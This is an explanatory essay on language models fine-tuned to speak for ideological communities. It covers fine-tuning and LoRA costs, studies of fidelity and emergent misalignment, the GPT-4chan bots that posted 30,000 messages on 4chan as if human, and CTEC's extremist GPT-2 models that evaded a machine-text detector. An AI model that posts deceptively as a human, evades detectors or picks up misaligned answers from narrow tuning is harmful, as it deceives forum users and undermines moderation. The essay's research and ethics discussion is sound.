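# Language models tuned to speak for ideological communities: research uses, misuse and access

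## What a community model is and how it is made

A community model is a language model that someone has trained further on the writing of one group, such as a party's supporters, the regulars of a web forum or the followers of an extremist movement, so that it writes and answers as members of the group would. This further training, called fine-tuning, starts with a base model, a general language model of the kind behind a chatbot. It uses a smaller, chosen set of texts to change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input text into a prediction of what comes next. Community models go back to at least 2022, when two examples appeared: CommunityLM, an academic pair of models for American Republicans and Democrats, and GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber tuned on posts from a message board known for abusive posts.

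Suppose a political scientist trains a model on several thousand posts from a forum of anti-tax libertarians, then asks it two hundred survey questions. A campaign for a new fuel duty downloads the same model and tests a dozen slogans on it to see which draws the least anger. A propagandist also downloads it and uses it to write replies on the forum under fifty invented names.

*Thorny Roses* (2023), which draws on a survey of language-technology professionals, defines dual use as the malicious reuse of tools or research results whose makers meant no harm. The definition depends on the intent of both the maker and the later user. It covers a propagandist who borrows a scholar's model, but not one who trains his own for propaganda, even if the two models are identical, because the harmful purpose came first. It also excludes accidental harm, such as when a moderator trusts a wrong answer from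 the model and bans somebody. A political campaign that tests slogans on the model is harder to classify, because testing slogans is ordinary politics and whether it becomes malicious depends on what the campaign then does with the winning slogan.

### Learning to predict the group's next word

Fine-tuning on posts is a guessing exercise. The model receives the opening words of a post and assigns a probability to every possible next word; the training program checks how much probability went to the word that the member actually wrote, and adjusts the weights so that this word would have scored a little higher. Then it moves to the next word. The quantity it tries to lower, the loss, is a sum over all the words of the post:

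L = −Σ log p(word | preceding words)

A confident correct guess costs almost nothing and a surprise costs a lot. Take the invented sentence "The new fuel duty is theft." If the base model gives "theft" a probability of 2%, that word adds 3.9 to the loss (using natural logarithms). If training lifts the probability to 30%, the word adds only 1.2. (In practice the unit is the token, which is a word or a piece of one.)

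The example also shows why a model cannot easily learn a group's vocabulary without learning its tone. "Theft" is a word the forum favours, but it also expresses an opinion about the duty and accuses whoever imposed it. The formula has no separate terms for the word, the opinion and the accusation, so raising the probability of "theft" raises all three together. Because probabilities must add up to one, milder words such as "unwelcome" become less likely. A builder who wants a politer model has to change the data, for example by deleting abusive posts, and the model then resembles the group less.

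There is decent evidence that tuning a model on a community's posts makes it write more like that community. In *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, Chu, He and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama-3 models on tweets from six communities concerned with dieting and body image, one of which promoted eating disorders. They compared the output with that of an untuned Llama-3 given 250 of the community's tweets in its prompt. For most communities, the tuned model came closer to the real tweets in emotional tone and toxicity. An annotator who knew these communities preferred the tuned model's tweet in 248 of 300 pairs. Memorising explains little of the result, because the researchers removed near-copies of the training tweets and asked for tweets on topics that the training tweets rarely named. However, the prompted model did better for the weight-loss-drug community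 on a measure of overall similarity in meaning. The finding on harmful content is weak, since it rests on 41 tweets that two experts placed in the same category of harm.

### What LoRA does to the cost

People who tune a model today usually take a shortcut, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), instead of adjusting all of its weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced the method in *LoRA* (2021).

A model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers, or matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million entries, and full fine-tuning may change every one. LoRA freezes this matrix, W, and trains two smaller ones, B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product, BA, has the same shape as W, and the tuned model uses W + BA in place of W. B and A have 65,536 entries each, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many as W has. The 16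 is the rank, which limits how many independent directions the change can take. B starts as all zeros, so the model is identical to the base model until the first training step.

Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed to train GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Adapting only some of the matrices, with a rank of 4, shrank the file that stores the result from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Developers can therefore share a community model as a small add-on that anyone with the base model can attach.

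LoRA loses little quality at this scale. *LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models. LoRA did equally well on small and medium-sized datasets with slightly more than two-thirds of the computation, and fell behind only when the data held more information than its thin matrices could store. A forum's posts will rarely reach that limit. Ten thousand tweets of 40 tokens each make 400,000 tokens, and at the typical loss of about one bit per token, memorizing them would take at most about 400,000 bits. Even a rank-1 LoRA on an 8-billion-weight Llama has 3 million trainable numbers.

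Tuning a community model can be cheap. In *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse*, Pazzaglia, Vendetti and colleagues (2025) tuned a 7-billion-weight Llama-2 on comments from 16 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums), most of them political. They trained about 40 million numbers, roughly 0.6% of the model, in two and a half hours. The paper reports one graphics processor in one place and eight in another, but even eight would come to twenty processor-hours, which cost tens of dollars to rent. Scholars and propagandists alike can afford that, but they still need the posts, a base model that can be tuned, and the patience to clean the data and check the output.

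### Turning posts into questions and answers

A model trained on raw posts is better at producing more posts than at filling in a questionnaire, which is what a social scientist usually wants it to do. *Community-Cross-Instruct* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2024) instead used a stronger model to read the forum and write the training material.

The researchers collected Reddit comments from 2019 to 2022, from five political forums and three about diet, and sorted them by topic. For each topic, they gave GPT-4o batches of 50 comments from each forum and asked for questions that the forums would answer differently, along with each forum's answer. GPT-4o had to rely only on the comments, not on what it already knew about the forums. The researchers used the open-ended questions and answers for training, about 230 to 300 pairs for each political forum before they set some aside, and the multiple-choice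 ones for testing. Using GPT-4o cost about $2 for the political forums and $5 for the diet forums, and each LoRA training run took around 30 seconds on one processor.

GPT-4o was instructed to give short, legible, grammatical answers. Data of this kind preserves a forum's positions but loses much of its swearing and rhythm, so it is more useful for researchers running surveys than for propagandists trying to blend in with the forum's members.

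The researchers compared the tuned models with an untuned model prompted in two ways. One prompt included 300 relevant comments, while the other only named the subreddit and asked for the answer its members would give. The table shows the share of answers that matched GPT-4o's answer key on topics absent from the training data. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, politics | Llama-3.1-8B, diet | GPT-3.5, politics | GPT-3.5, diet |
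|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 comments in the input | 20.2 | 27.3 | 50.1 | 58.6 |
| Subreddit named in the input | 54.9 | 58.9 | 64.2 | 61.1 |
| Tuned | 55.5 | 61.3 | 62.6 | 63.7 |
| Tuned, and subreddit named | 60.9 | 60.3 | 66.5 | 62.6 |

Tuning beats pasted comments everywhere, but the huge margin with Llama reflects Llama's trouble with the long input more than the benefit of tuning. In the main test, where topics could overlap with the training data, a large share of Llama's replies to that input had nothing to do with the question. Tuning does about as well as giving the model only the subreddit's name. Each political forum's test had only a few dozen questions, so gaps of two or three points mean little. The answer key is also shaky. When human annotators who had searched the forums answered a sample of the questions, they agreed with GPT-4o 50% to 75% of the time, depending on the forum.

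The base model's training data already includes enough text from a well-known forum for the model to imitate it fairly well when prompted. Tuning has a clearer advantage over prompting for groups that have no name to put in a prompt, such as a cluster of accounts that share one another's posts.

### Tuned, prompted and uncensored models

News reports often run together three things that work differently. A forum of home brewers makes a harmless illustration.

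Fine-tuning a model on posts from a homebrewing forum changes the model's weights. When asked what to do at the weekend, the model may then suggest starting a stout and use the forum's slang, without being instructed to.

Prompting does not change a model's weights. A user can tell an ordinary chatbot to answer as a keen home brewer would, and it will do so until the instruction is removed. *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty* (2025) used one sentence to cast a model as a pro-Russian military blogger. The model's framing of two events in the war in Ukraine largely matched what human annotators had recorded. *Handle with CARE* (2026) tested Google's Gemini models on 207 subreddits. Telling a model about the community brought its attitudes much closer to the community's real ones, especially with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. As base models improve, it therefore becomes harder for a tuned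 model to outperform a prompted one.

An uncensored model is an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) that somebody has altered so that it rarely refuses requests. For example, it will write a rude limerick about a rival brewing club that the original model declined to write. The alteration does not give the model any political leaning it did not already have. CopyCop, a Russian influence network, ran uncensored models.

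Models are often uncensored by fine-tuning, which is one reason people confuse them with community models. But the two kinds of training have different effects. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) compared models tuned only to stop refusing with models tuned on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security holes. The models tuned to stop refusing complied with harmful requests but otherwise changed little. Those tuned on insecure code still refused most openly harmful requests, yet gave malicious answers to innocent questions unrelated to programming.

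### Shifts beyond the training topic

That second result matters for anyone who trains a model on a group's posts, because the effects of training can extend beyond the topic of the training data. After tuning on the insecure code, GPT-4o gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of selected questions, up from none before tuning. For the more capable GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. The broad effect did not appear when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as something the user had asked for, for example for teaching.

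Political outlook spreads from one subject to others in a similar way. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 dry, defensible answers about economics, either all leaning left or all leaning right. The right-leaning set moved the model's average position on other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, to the right by 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. The left-leaning set moved it to the left by 0.17. Fifty workplace advice answers with a progressive slant had nearly as large an effect as the left-leaning economics answers. Models tuned to the right even chose "right", "clockwise" and "starboard" somewhat more often in questions about physical directions.

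Graham and colleagues also put five of the training examples into the untuned model's prompt. This reproduced most of the shift on economics but much less of it on other subjects, where tuning therefore had an effect that prompting did not. The effect of tuning was smaller in Google's open-weight Gemma-3, and only slight when measured with an outside set of opinion-survey questions. Mixing in an equal amount of neutral data removed most of the rightward shift and about half of the leftward one.

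Why this happens is unsettled. One explanation is that the base model already contains many possible characters and that narrow training strengthens one of them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation for one Qwen model. Researchers found a pattern of internal activity that existed before any tuning. Blocking it during tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the untuned model produced them in up to 45.4% of cases. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) still treats the cause as open.

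Most of these experiments used answers written by another model, and real forum posts may behave differently. If real posts have the same effect, a model tuned on a forum that discusses only fuel duty will also produce opinions on policing. Those opinions will come from what the base model had already learned to associate with such people, and a scholar could mistake them for the forum's own.

### Three views and four questions

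Researchers disagree about what to release. Graham and colleagues published their training data but kept back the tuned weights, Chu and colleagues promised to release code only to researchers who ask for it and have a legitimate purpose, and He and colleagues put their code and data on a public site. These choices reflect a wider disagreement. Some people think builders should release community models openly, some think builders should restrict them to vetted users, and some think nobody should build them. They differ partly in their values, but much of the dispute is about four questions of fact: how faithfully a community model represents its community, whether imitating an audience helps anyone to persuade it, whether the models help to prevent radicalization, and how much tuning adds to what propagandists can already do with a prompt or an uncensored model.

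## The case for open release, and the dispute over GPT-4chan

Supporters of open release argue that restricting access to a community model protects nobody. The posts are usually public, the base model is free and tuning costs little, so anyone who wants to misuse such a model can make one. An open model also lets outsiders rerun the builder's tests and catch mistakes. Supporters also say that critics who want a model withdrawn should be able to point to somebody it has hurt.

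Some research does need the weights, or at least the probabilities that a chat window does not show. One use is detecting abuse by comparing how probable a comment is under two models:

score = log p(comment | tuned model) − log p(comment | base model)

Rare words make a comment improbable under both models, and subtracting the base model's log-probability from the tuned model's largely cancels that effect. If the tuned model gives the comment 100 times the probability that the base model does, the score is 4.6 (in natural logarithms), which suggests that the comment resembles the group's posts. Yannic Kilcher, the YouTuber who made GPT-4chan, proposed this use on the model's documentation page, *GPT-4chan* (written under the name ykilcher), and described his first results as promising. Because the score measures resemblance to the group, a polite post in the group's jargon could also score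 high.

People on both sides cite the case of GPT-4chan. Within three weeks of its release in June 2022, hundreds of AI researchers had condemned Kilcher's use of it.

### From a public archive to 30,000 posts

4chan is an anonymous message board. Its /pol/ ("politically incorrect") board is notorious for racism, antisemitism, misogyny and conspiracy theories. *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) presented an archive of 3.3 million /pol/ threads, containing 134.5 million posts from June 2016 to November 2019. 4chan had deleted these posts. The researchers hoped the archive would help people study the board, its influence on the wider web, and language processing.

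Kilcher trained GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, on the archive for one full pass. The project took him about three months. He was pleased with the result, calling it good "in a terrible sense" because it captured the board's mix of offensiveness, nihilism, trolling and distrust.

Kilcher then let bots post the model's output on /pol/ without telling anyone. Mellor (2022) reported in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* that ten bots wrote 30,000 posts over two 24-hour periods. About 15,000 of these came within a single day, and Kilcher estimated that they made up more than a tenth of the board's posts that day. His estimate is plausible, since the archive averages a little over 100,000 posts a day.

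Users quickly became suspicious because one poster, apparently in the Seychelles, kept turning up in every thread. Some suspected a government agent or a whole team, while others dismissed the idea of a bot because the replies seemed too human. The bots eventually gave themselves away by posting empty replies. Real users often post a picture with no text, and the bots had learned this habit from the archive but could not post pictures. After Kilcher removed the bots, users went on accusing one another of being bots.

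On June 3, 2022, Kilcher published a video about the experiment. He also released a website where anyone could try the model, code for running it on a server, and the model's weights, which he uploaded to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He withheld the code that ran the bots but offered their conversation logs to researchers who contacted him. Andrey Kurenkov, writing in The Gradient (2022), found messages on Kilcher's public chat server showing that he had first meant to write a paper on the experiment as a kind of Turing test. By the time of Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022), Kilcher was calling the experiment "a prank and light-hearted trolling".

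People downloaded the model more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face closed access. By then, copies existed elsewhere. One user put the weights on the Internet Archive and the remaining files on GitHub, and posted both links in the model's Hugging Face discussion. On his page, Kilcher disclaims any connection with such copies, but he lists checksums, short codes that let downloaders confirm that a copy matches the original.

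### The demand for a concrete harm

Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont, opened that discussion in *Decision to Post*, under the name KCramer. She could understand training and testing the model, but not letting it post 30,000 unfiltered messages. Others objected to the free download, and Kilcher replied by asking for an actual instance of harm that resulted from GPT-4chan's availability and would have been impossible with GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words".

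This requires a harm that has already happened and that only this model could have caused. Evidence of past harm was a lot to ask for on June 6, three days after the release. Kurenkov compared it to publishing a malware toolkit and declaring it safe a few days later because nobody had reported an attack yet. Os Keyes, a doctoral candidate at the University of Washington, told Vice that the harm was foreseeable, and that someone who throws fuel cards over a prison wall need not wait for the first parolee to start a fire before admitting the mistake.

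Other critics argued that this sort of harm would never show up as a single instance. Jonathan Mannhart compared Kilcher to a polluter who asks to see one case of lung cancer that his smoke caused. Anna Rogers compared the effect of abusive posts on mental health to passive smoking, whose harm accumulates. Roman Ring, an engineer at DeepMind, thought it "not impossible" that the bots had pushed somebody over the edge.

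The pollution analogy explains why a real harm might have no identifiable victim, but it does not show that the bots caused any harm. Researchers can establish the effects of smoke by comparing people who breathed more of it with people who breathed less. None of these critics had a comparable measurement for readers of /pol/, and Kilcher had a reasonable point that the board's users were reading much the same material before his bots arrived. He told Vice that his bots were "by far the mildest, most timid content" there. Cramer guessed that perhaps 20,000 of the 30,000 posts were toxic, but she was extrapolating from four trials of the public demo, three of which had gone badly.

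Ring and Rogers were also talking about the bots' posts, whereas Kilcher had asked about the download. Someone can think the posts did damage but see no reason to withdraw the weights, or think /pol/ could not be harmed further but worry about how a stranger might use the model on a site for teenagers.

Kilcher and Kurenkov disagreed about how much work the downloadable model saves someone who wants to misuse it. Kilcher admitted that the effect of releasing more information "is never exactly zero" but doubted that it was significant here. He pointed out that most websites require a login, that even 4chan had blocked his bots, and that he had not released the posting code. He also said that the model was hard to steer towards a particular target. Kurenkov answered in The Gradient that Kilcher had done the first several steps for everyone else by explaining the method, training the model and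 supplying the code to run it. None of that is trivial for a programmer who knows nothing about AI, and GPT-J would need further work before it produced abuse as readily.

Both descriptions are accurate, and neither man put a figure on the saving. Arthur Holland Michel, a writer on AI for the International Committee of the Red Cross, worried that if one person could post 30,000 comments in a few days, a coordinated team could post far more. But that volume came from the posting software and from a board that lets people post without an account, and releasing the weights supplied neither. The weights supplied a style, which matters more to someone trying to pass as a regular on /pol/ than to someone who only wants to flood a site with insults.

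Kilcher's position weakens the case for openness. If GPT-J could already do everything harmful that GPT-4chan could, researchers could presumably have got much of the benefit from GPT-J too. Kurenkov granted that the release could save researchers time and resources, though it would save trolls the same time. He pointed to four earlier projects that had used models to generate hate speech to train detectors, none of which had released a model trained to generate it.

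Kurenkov thought it clear that academics had not made those 1,400 downloads, but a download counter does not record users' jobs or intentions, so it cannot show who benefited. In KCramer's thread, one user who could no longer load the model wanted it for research, while another was glad to have got it running before the "arbiters of morality" stepped in. The clearest harm to a named person was the transphobic and other hateful messages that people, rather than the model, sent to Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher in Adelaide who had led the criticism. Kilcher condemned the messages.

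### Building it, posting with it, giving it away

Oakden-Rayner saw "nothing wrong with making a 4chan-based model and testing how it behaves". She objected to unrestricted access, because Kilcher had already shown what a user might do with the model by running bots, without anyone's consent, on a forum that she described as full of teenagers. She wanted applicants to register, describe their research and sign an agreement, as researchers do to use some collections of medical data.

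Kilcher replied that the experiment had nothing to do with Hugging Face, which was only storing the files. But he had restricted access to two other parts of the project, the logs and the bot code. Kurenkov asked why he had not done the same with the weights, which he could have sent to researchers who emailed him. In Kilcher's defence, he had contacted Hugging Face before the release. Lewis Tunstall, who replied for the company on Twitter, said its feature for restricting access was not ready. Tunstall thought the company should probably have asked Kilcher to wait.

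Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". After much internal debate, the company still decided at first to keep the model up, provided that the model's page and the video carried clear warnings and that the feature for trying the model on its page stayed off. Delangue said that it was useful to see what training on such data does, that the model drew attention to weaknesses in existing tests, and that it might help researchers analyse a part of the web that already ends up in the training data of large models.

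Several users replied that turning off the box did little, because the danger was that people with the weights could automate posting. They asked the company to suspend downloads until it could control access. Hugging Face rushed out its new access gate on June 7 and then stopped downloads altogether. Its notice on the model's page defines misuse as intentionally generating harmful content, such as hate speech or spam, on websites that prohibit bots. The company enforced this rule about use by blocking downloads for all users, including those who had not broken it.

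Two weeks later, the Stanford professors Percy Liang and Rob Reich circulated a statement titled "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan". By July 5 it had 360 signatures, many from people at leading universities and AI companies. The signatories included Papasavva and Zannettou, who had helped publish the archive that Kilcher used. Liang and Reich accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as to detect or understand it. They condemned Kilcher for using the model to post deceptively as if it were human, and called for his censure. *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*, in AI Business, wrongly reported that the signatories were condemning the model's creation. The statement therefore gives little support to either side on open release, since a person could sign it and still think that the weights should be free to download.

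Kilcher had defenders too. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* called a condemnation aimed at one independent researcher "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". In *Automated Trolling* (2022), Annette Vee, a scholar of writing, doubted that the signatories had an "AI community" to speak for, since a few hundred credentialed researchers were addressing thousands or perhaps millions of hobbyists who had free tools and no ethics board. She also asked where responsibility should stop, since Kilcher made the model but other people wrote the posts, collected them, built the base model and ran the site that hosted it. Her argument makes it harder to single out Kilcher for the model's existence, but it does much less to excuse the bots, which he alone decided to run.

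### Was the model "more truthful"?

Kilcher's best-known argument for the model's scientific value was its score on the TruthfulQA test. He said in the video that tuning on 4chan "measurably leads to a more truthful model", and he reported on his documentation page that GPT-4chan significantly outperformed GPT-J and GPT-3 on the test. Delangue cited the same result when he explained why Hugging Face had kept the model up.

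A model that learns to predict human writing also learns the false things that people often write, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions to draw out such errors, on subjects including health, law and superstition. They produced 437 of the questions by testing drafts on the largest GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently answered correctly. They then used what they had learned to write the other 380 without testing them on the model.

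In the multiple-choice version of the test, each question has one correct answer and usually four or five wrong ones, and the program checks whether the model assigns the correct answer the highest probability. The wrong answers include popular misconceptions, so a model that has learned those misconceptions can score worse than random guessing, as most of the models Lin and colleagues tested did.

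Below chance, a model can improve by becoming more random. Suppose that a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly and that blind guessing gets a share *c*. Now suppose that some training damages the model, so that on a fraction *r* of the questions it in effect guesses. Its new score is

(1 − r)a + rc = a + r(c − a)

If a model's accuracy *a* is lower than the chance rate *c*, its score rises as it guesses on a larger share *r* of the questions. For example, using invented figures, a model that scores 19% on a test where guessing gets 22.6% would rise to 20.8% if it guessed on half of the questions, and to 22.6% if it guessed on all of them, without learning anything about the subjects tested. To show that a model is more truthful, a builder has to get its score clearly above the chance rate.

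GPT-4chan scored 22.5% on the multiple-choice test, about the same as the 22.6% expected from random guessing. Kurenkov concluded in The Gradient that tuning had probably made the model forget some misconceptions and answer more randomly. He predicted that tuning GPT-J on random strings of characters would raise its score further. He did not test this, but it follows if the strings destroy what the model knew, because the model would then be guessing at random.

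Model size had a similarly odd effect. On the multiple-choice questions, Lin and colleagues found the 6-billion-weight GPT-J 12% less truthful than a related model with 125 million weights. The smaller model would be a poor source of facts, but it scored higher because it had learned less of what people say, including their mistakes.

GPT-4chan also beat the older models on the other version of the test, which asks for a written answer. The weakness of this version is its definition of truthful. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so "No comment" passes, and so does a true but irrelevant remark. When they asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 gave the superstition, while the smallest answered only "You smash a mirror", which counts as truthful although it hardly answers the question.

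The researchers knew about this problem, so they also scored whether answers were informative. Their best model was truthful 58% of the time but both truthful and informative only 21% of the time, so most of its truthful answers were uninformative. A human volunteer was truthful 94% of the time and both truthful and informative 87% of the time. A model that has learned to reply as /pol/ users do may often ignore the question, which doesn't count as untruthful under this definition. Kurenkov suggested this as a possible explanation for GPT-4chan's written score. Testing it would require knowing what share of the model's answers were both truthful and informative.

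Kilcher later argued that he was exposing a flaw in the test, and Vee accepted this as a legitimate contribution to AI research. The demonstration was vivid, since few people would believe that training on /pol/ makes a model honest. But in 2021 Lin and colleagues had already reported the below-chance scores and explained how the test treats evasive answers. Kurenkov didn't need the weights to rebut the claim either, because the published scores and the TruthfulQA paper were enough. The weights would have mattered if someone had suspected that the scores were wrong.

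Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, have since replaced the test's long list of options with one true and one false answer, because a model that sees all the options together could pick the odd one out without knowing the facts. They also reported that the most capable models now tend to score highest, partly because companies train them to be truthful after the initial training on web text. The conditions that helped GPT-4chan score well in 2022 have largely gone.

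### Later models trained on 4chan

Blocking GPT-4chan did not remove models derived from it. *ChanMalion*, which merges equal parts of a chat model named Pygmalion and a 4chan-tuned GPT-J that appears to be Kilcher's, was still on Hugging Face in November 2025.

In early 2025, a developer called v2ray released two new models under nearly the same name as GPT-4chan. In *GPT4chan Series Release*, v2ray said that nobody had seriously tuned a model on 4chan data for a long time, that the new models were fun to talk to, and that probing them was a way to analyse the site. The models have 8 billion and 24 billion weights and were trained mostly on posts from 2023. The data covers a selection of boards but leaves out /pol/, the board that made GPT-4chan notorious. The developer asked people to use the models only for research and to moderate the output before posting it.

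The history of these models only partly supports the claim that anyone can rebuild a withheld model. In *GPT4chan 24B*, v2ray reports that training the larger model took eight high-end processors and 4,000 steps, which a hobbyist could manage by renting the hardware. Within weeks of the release, another user, wassname, had retrained the smaller model to hold ordinary conversations and posted the result as *GPT4chan-8B-sft-ultrachat*. But by v2ray's account, a long gap followed Kilcher's model, even though his data and base model were freely available throughout. Either few people wanted such a model or the work put them off, in which case a ready-made download does make a difference.

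Hosts have placed few restrictions on the new models. In April 2026, the page for the larger one listed its files with no sign of an access gate, under the permissive MIT licence common for free software. Featherless, a company that runs models for paying customers, also offers it, and the description on its page, *GPT4chan 24B*, mentions research purposes. Featherless also lists a small Qwen model, *qwen2.5 fourchan s1098 lr1em05 r32 a64 e1*, with a warning that its maker trained it "bad on purpose".

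SicariusSicariiStuff (2026) also revives the claim about test scores in *Assistant_Pepe_70B*, which describes a general assistant that tends to troll and almost never refuses requests. The developer reports that it ranked first among models of its size on a benchmark of uncensored models and scored higher for intelligence than the Llama model it was built on, and treats this as support for the idea that 4chan data improves models. Testing that idea would require tuning the same Llama model on an equal amount of other lively conversation and comparing the two. The scores also reveal little about community models, because this is an assistant with a personality rather than an imitation of a board.

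The different treatment probably has more to do with the developers' conduct than with their use of 4chan data. Hugging Face hosted even the /pol/ model until the bots, the video and the complaints made it a public controversy. The later developers left out /pol/ or built something other than an imitation of it, and none of them announced that they had secretly deployed their models on a forum.

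## The case for building the models but restricting access

Oakden-Rayner thought it was fine to build GPT-4chan but wanted people to apply before they could use it. Some terrorism researchers had reached a similar position three years earlier. On this view, the people who defend forums against propaganda need to know what a model tuned on extremist text can do, and whether a detector can catch its output, before propagandists find out, and this requires building one. Qualified people should therefore build and test such models and publish their findings, but withhold the weights and the training text.

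The case for restricting access depends on researchers being able to publish their findings without releasing the model. Often they can, since a detector's error rate is useful to moderators and can't be used to generate propaganda. But when the finding is that a cheap method works, publishing it also reveals the method.

### CTEC's four tuned models

The founding example is a 2019 study by the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie published it as an appendix to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on its language model GPT-2. They suspected that an extremist could tune a model on a few manifestos and generate endless similar text. People might then use that text to introduce newcomers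 to the ideology, or to signal to existing members in ordinary conversations.

The researchers compiled four small collections. The white supremacist one contained the manifestos of five attackers, and the jihadist one contained translated speeches by the leader of the Islamic State. For anarchism they used a radical environmentalist magazine and a book. For Marxism-Leninism they used older works by Lenin, Mao, Gaddafi and Peru's Shining Path, because recent writing by such groups is rare. The collections differ in genre and period as well as ideology, which makes the resulting models easier to tell apart.

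CTEC tuned a separate GPT-2 model on each collection and drew about 50 outputs from each model. Every output began with the words "The greatest danger facing the world today is". The researchers fed the last sentence of the model's continuation back in as the next prompt, repeated this until they had done it three times, and joined the four pieces. Because the later pieces continued the model's own text, the method tested whether the model would stay on its theme.

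Scoring an ideology directly is hard, so CTEC measured stand-ins for it. One was a keyword score known as tf-idf, which in its usual form is

score = (frequency of the word in one set of texts) × log(number of sets ÷ number of sets that contain the word)

With five sets of texts, a word that appears in all of them scores zero however common it is, because log 1 is 0. A word that appears in only one set has its frequency multiplied by 1.6. The top words from the tuned models fitted their ideologies, while those from untuned GPT-2 were a mixture.

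CTEC also used topic clustering, in which a program sorts texts into a fixed number of groups by the words they share. With four groups, the program clearly separated the ideologies. CTEC concluded that GPT-2 "relatively quickly integrates the nuances of the ideology" in its training data.

Judging by the word lists CTEC printed, a second clustering method picked out only two of the four ideologies. One topic is plainly Marxist ("proletariat", "bourgeoisie") and another is plainly jihadist, but a third consists largely of everyday words such as "say", "go" and "know", and the last mixes "european" and "nation" with "anarchist". CTEC thought the method had missed only right-wing extremism.

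Keywords also don't show when an output changes sides. One output from the white supremacist model attacked imperialism and Christianity for several lines before returning to hostility towards Islam. CTEC traced this to a manifesto whose writer sets out common arguments against Christianity to refute them. The model had learned both the arguments and the rebuttals, but not which of them the writer believed. The anarchist model's printed sample is a dry passage about income inequality that reads more like an economics blog than an anarchist magazine. It includes a claim that countries with left-wing governments tend to be more unequal. CTEC mentioned "a small number of inconsistencies" but did not count them, although there were only about 200 prompted outputs to read.

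The models may also have copied their training text. CTEC trained each one for 500 epochs and said it chose that limit to prevent overfitting. An epoch normally means one pass through all the data, and 500 passes over a small collection would make a model more likely to reproduce it. Perhaps CTEC meant 500 training steps. Either way, it did not describe any search for copied passages, and a model that copied its manifestos would do well on both the keywords and the clusters.

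CTEC then ran the text through Grover, a detector not trained on these models' output. In a small sample, Grover flagged the tuned models' text as machine-written much less often than untuned GPT-2's text. OpenAI saw a similar effect when it tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews. Detection accuracy dropped to 76%, compared with the 50% that guessing would score.

Grover still labelled nearly all the human text correctly, which CTEC found somewhat reassuring. The researchers argued that if a detector almost never flags human text, even one or two flagged posts in a hundred are grounds for suspecting a network of accounts. This only works if false alarms are very rare, which a small sample cannot establish. A detector that correctly labels 50 out of 50 human texts could still have a false-alarm rate of nearly 6%. At that rate, a network of real people would have more posts flagged than the one or two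 in a hundred that are meant to justify suspicion.

### GPT-2's staged release

CTEC did this work as a partner of OpenAI, which was deciding how much of GPT-2 to release. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but published only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released the larger versions one at a time over the next nine months.

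Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested the three larger versions on 200 people each. Each person read one machine-written news story about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and rated how clear, accurate and believable it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score out of 10.

| Released in 2019 | Number of weights | Mean credibility score |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not tested |
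| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, and OpenAI gave the small gap as a reason to release the last one. This is an argument from marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. Marginal risk is a sensible way to judge a single release, but in a series, each release makes the next look less risky by comparison, so a company that moves in small enough steps can justify every one.

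CTEC was one of OpenAI's four partner organisations. In August, OpenAI had written that a partner's findings could change its plan to release the full GPT-2 model, but CTEC's findings did not change it. In November, OpenAI released the full base model without access restrictions on the same day that CTEC announced its report, the founding study for restricted access. OpenAI listed "GPT-2 can be fine-tuned for misuse" as the second of five findings.

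OpenAI had other reasons to go ahead. Solaiman and colleagues monitored forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people who understood little about the technology, and no sign that anyone was building a tool. They said they could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that "security through obscurity" would no longer work once OpenAI had described the model and released smaller versions, because a determined group could rebuild it.

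They still defended the delay because it had given researchers time to study the risks and the public time to become warier of what it reads. They expected staged release to hinder mainly people with low or moderate skill, and recommended that developers keep sharing models with outside partners before a general release.

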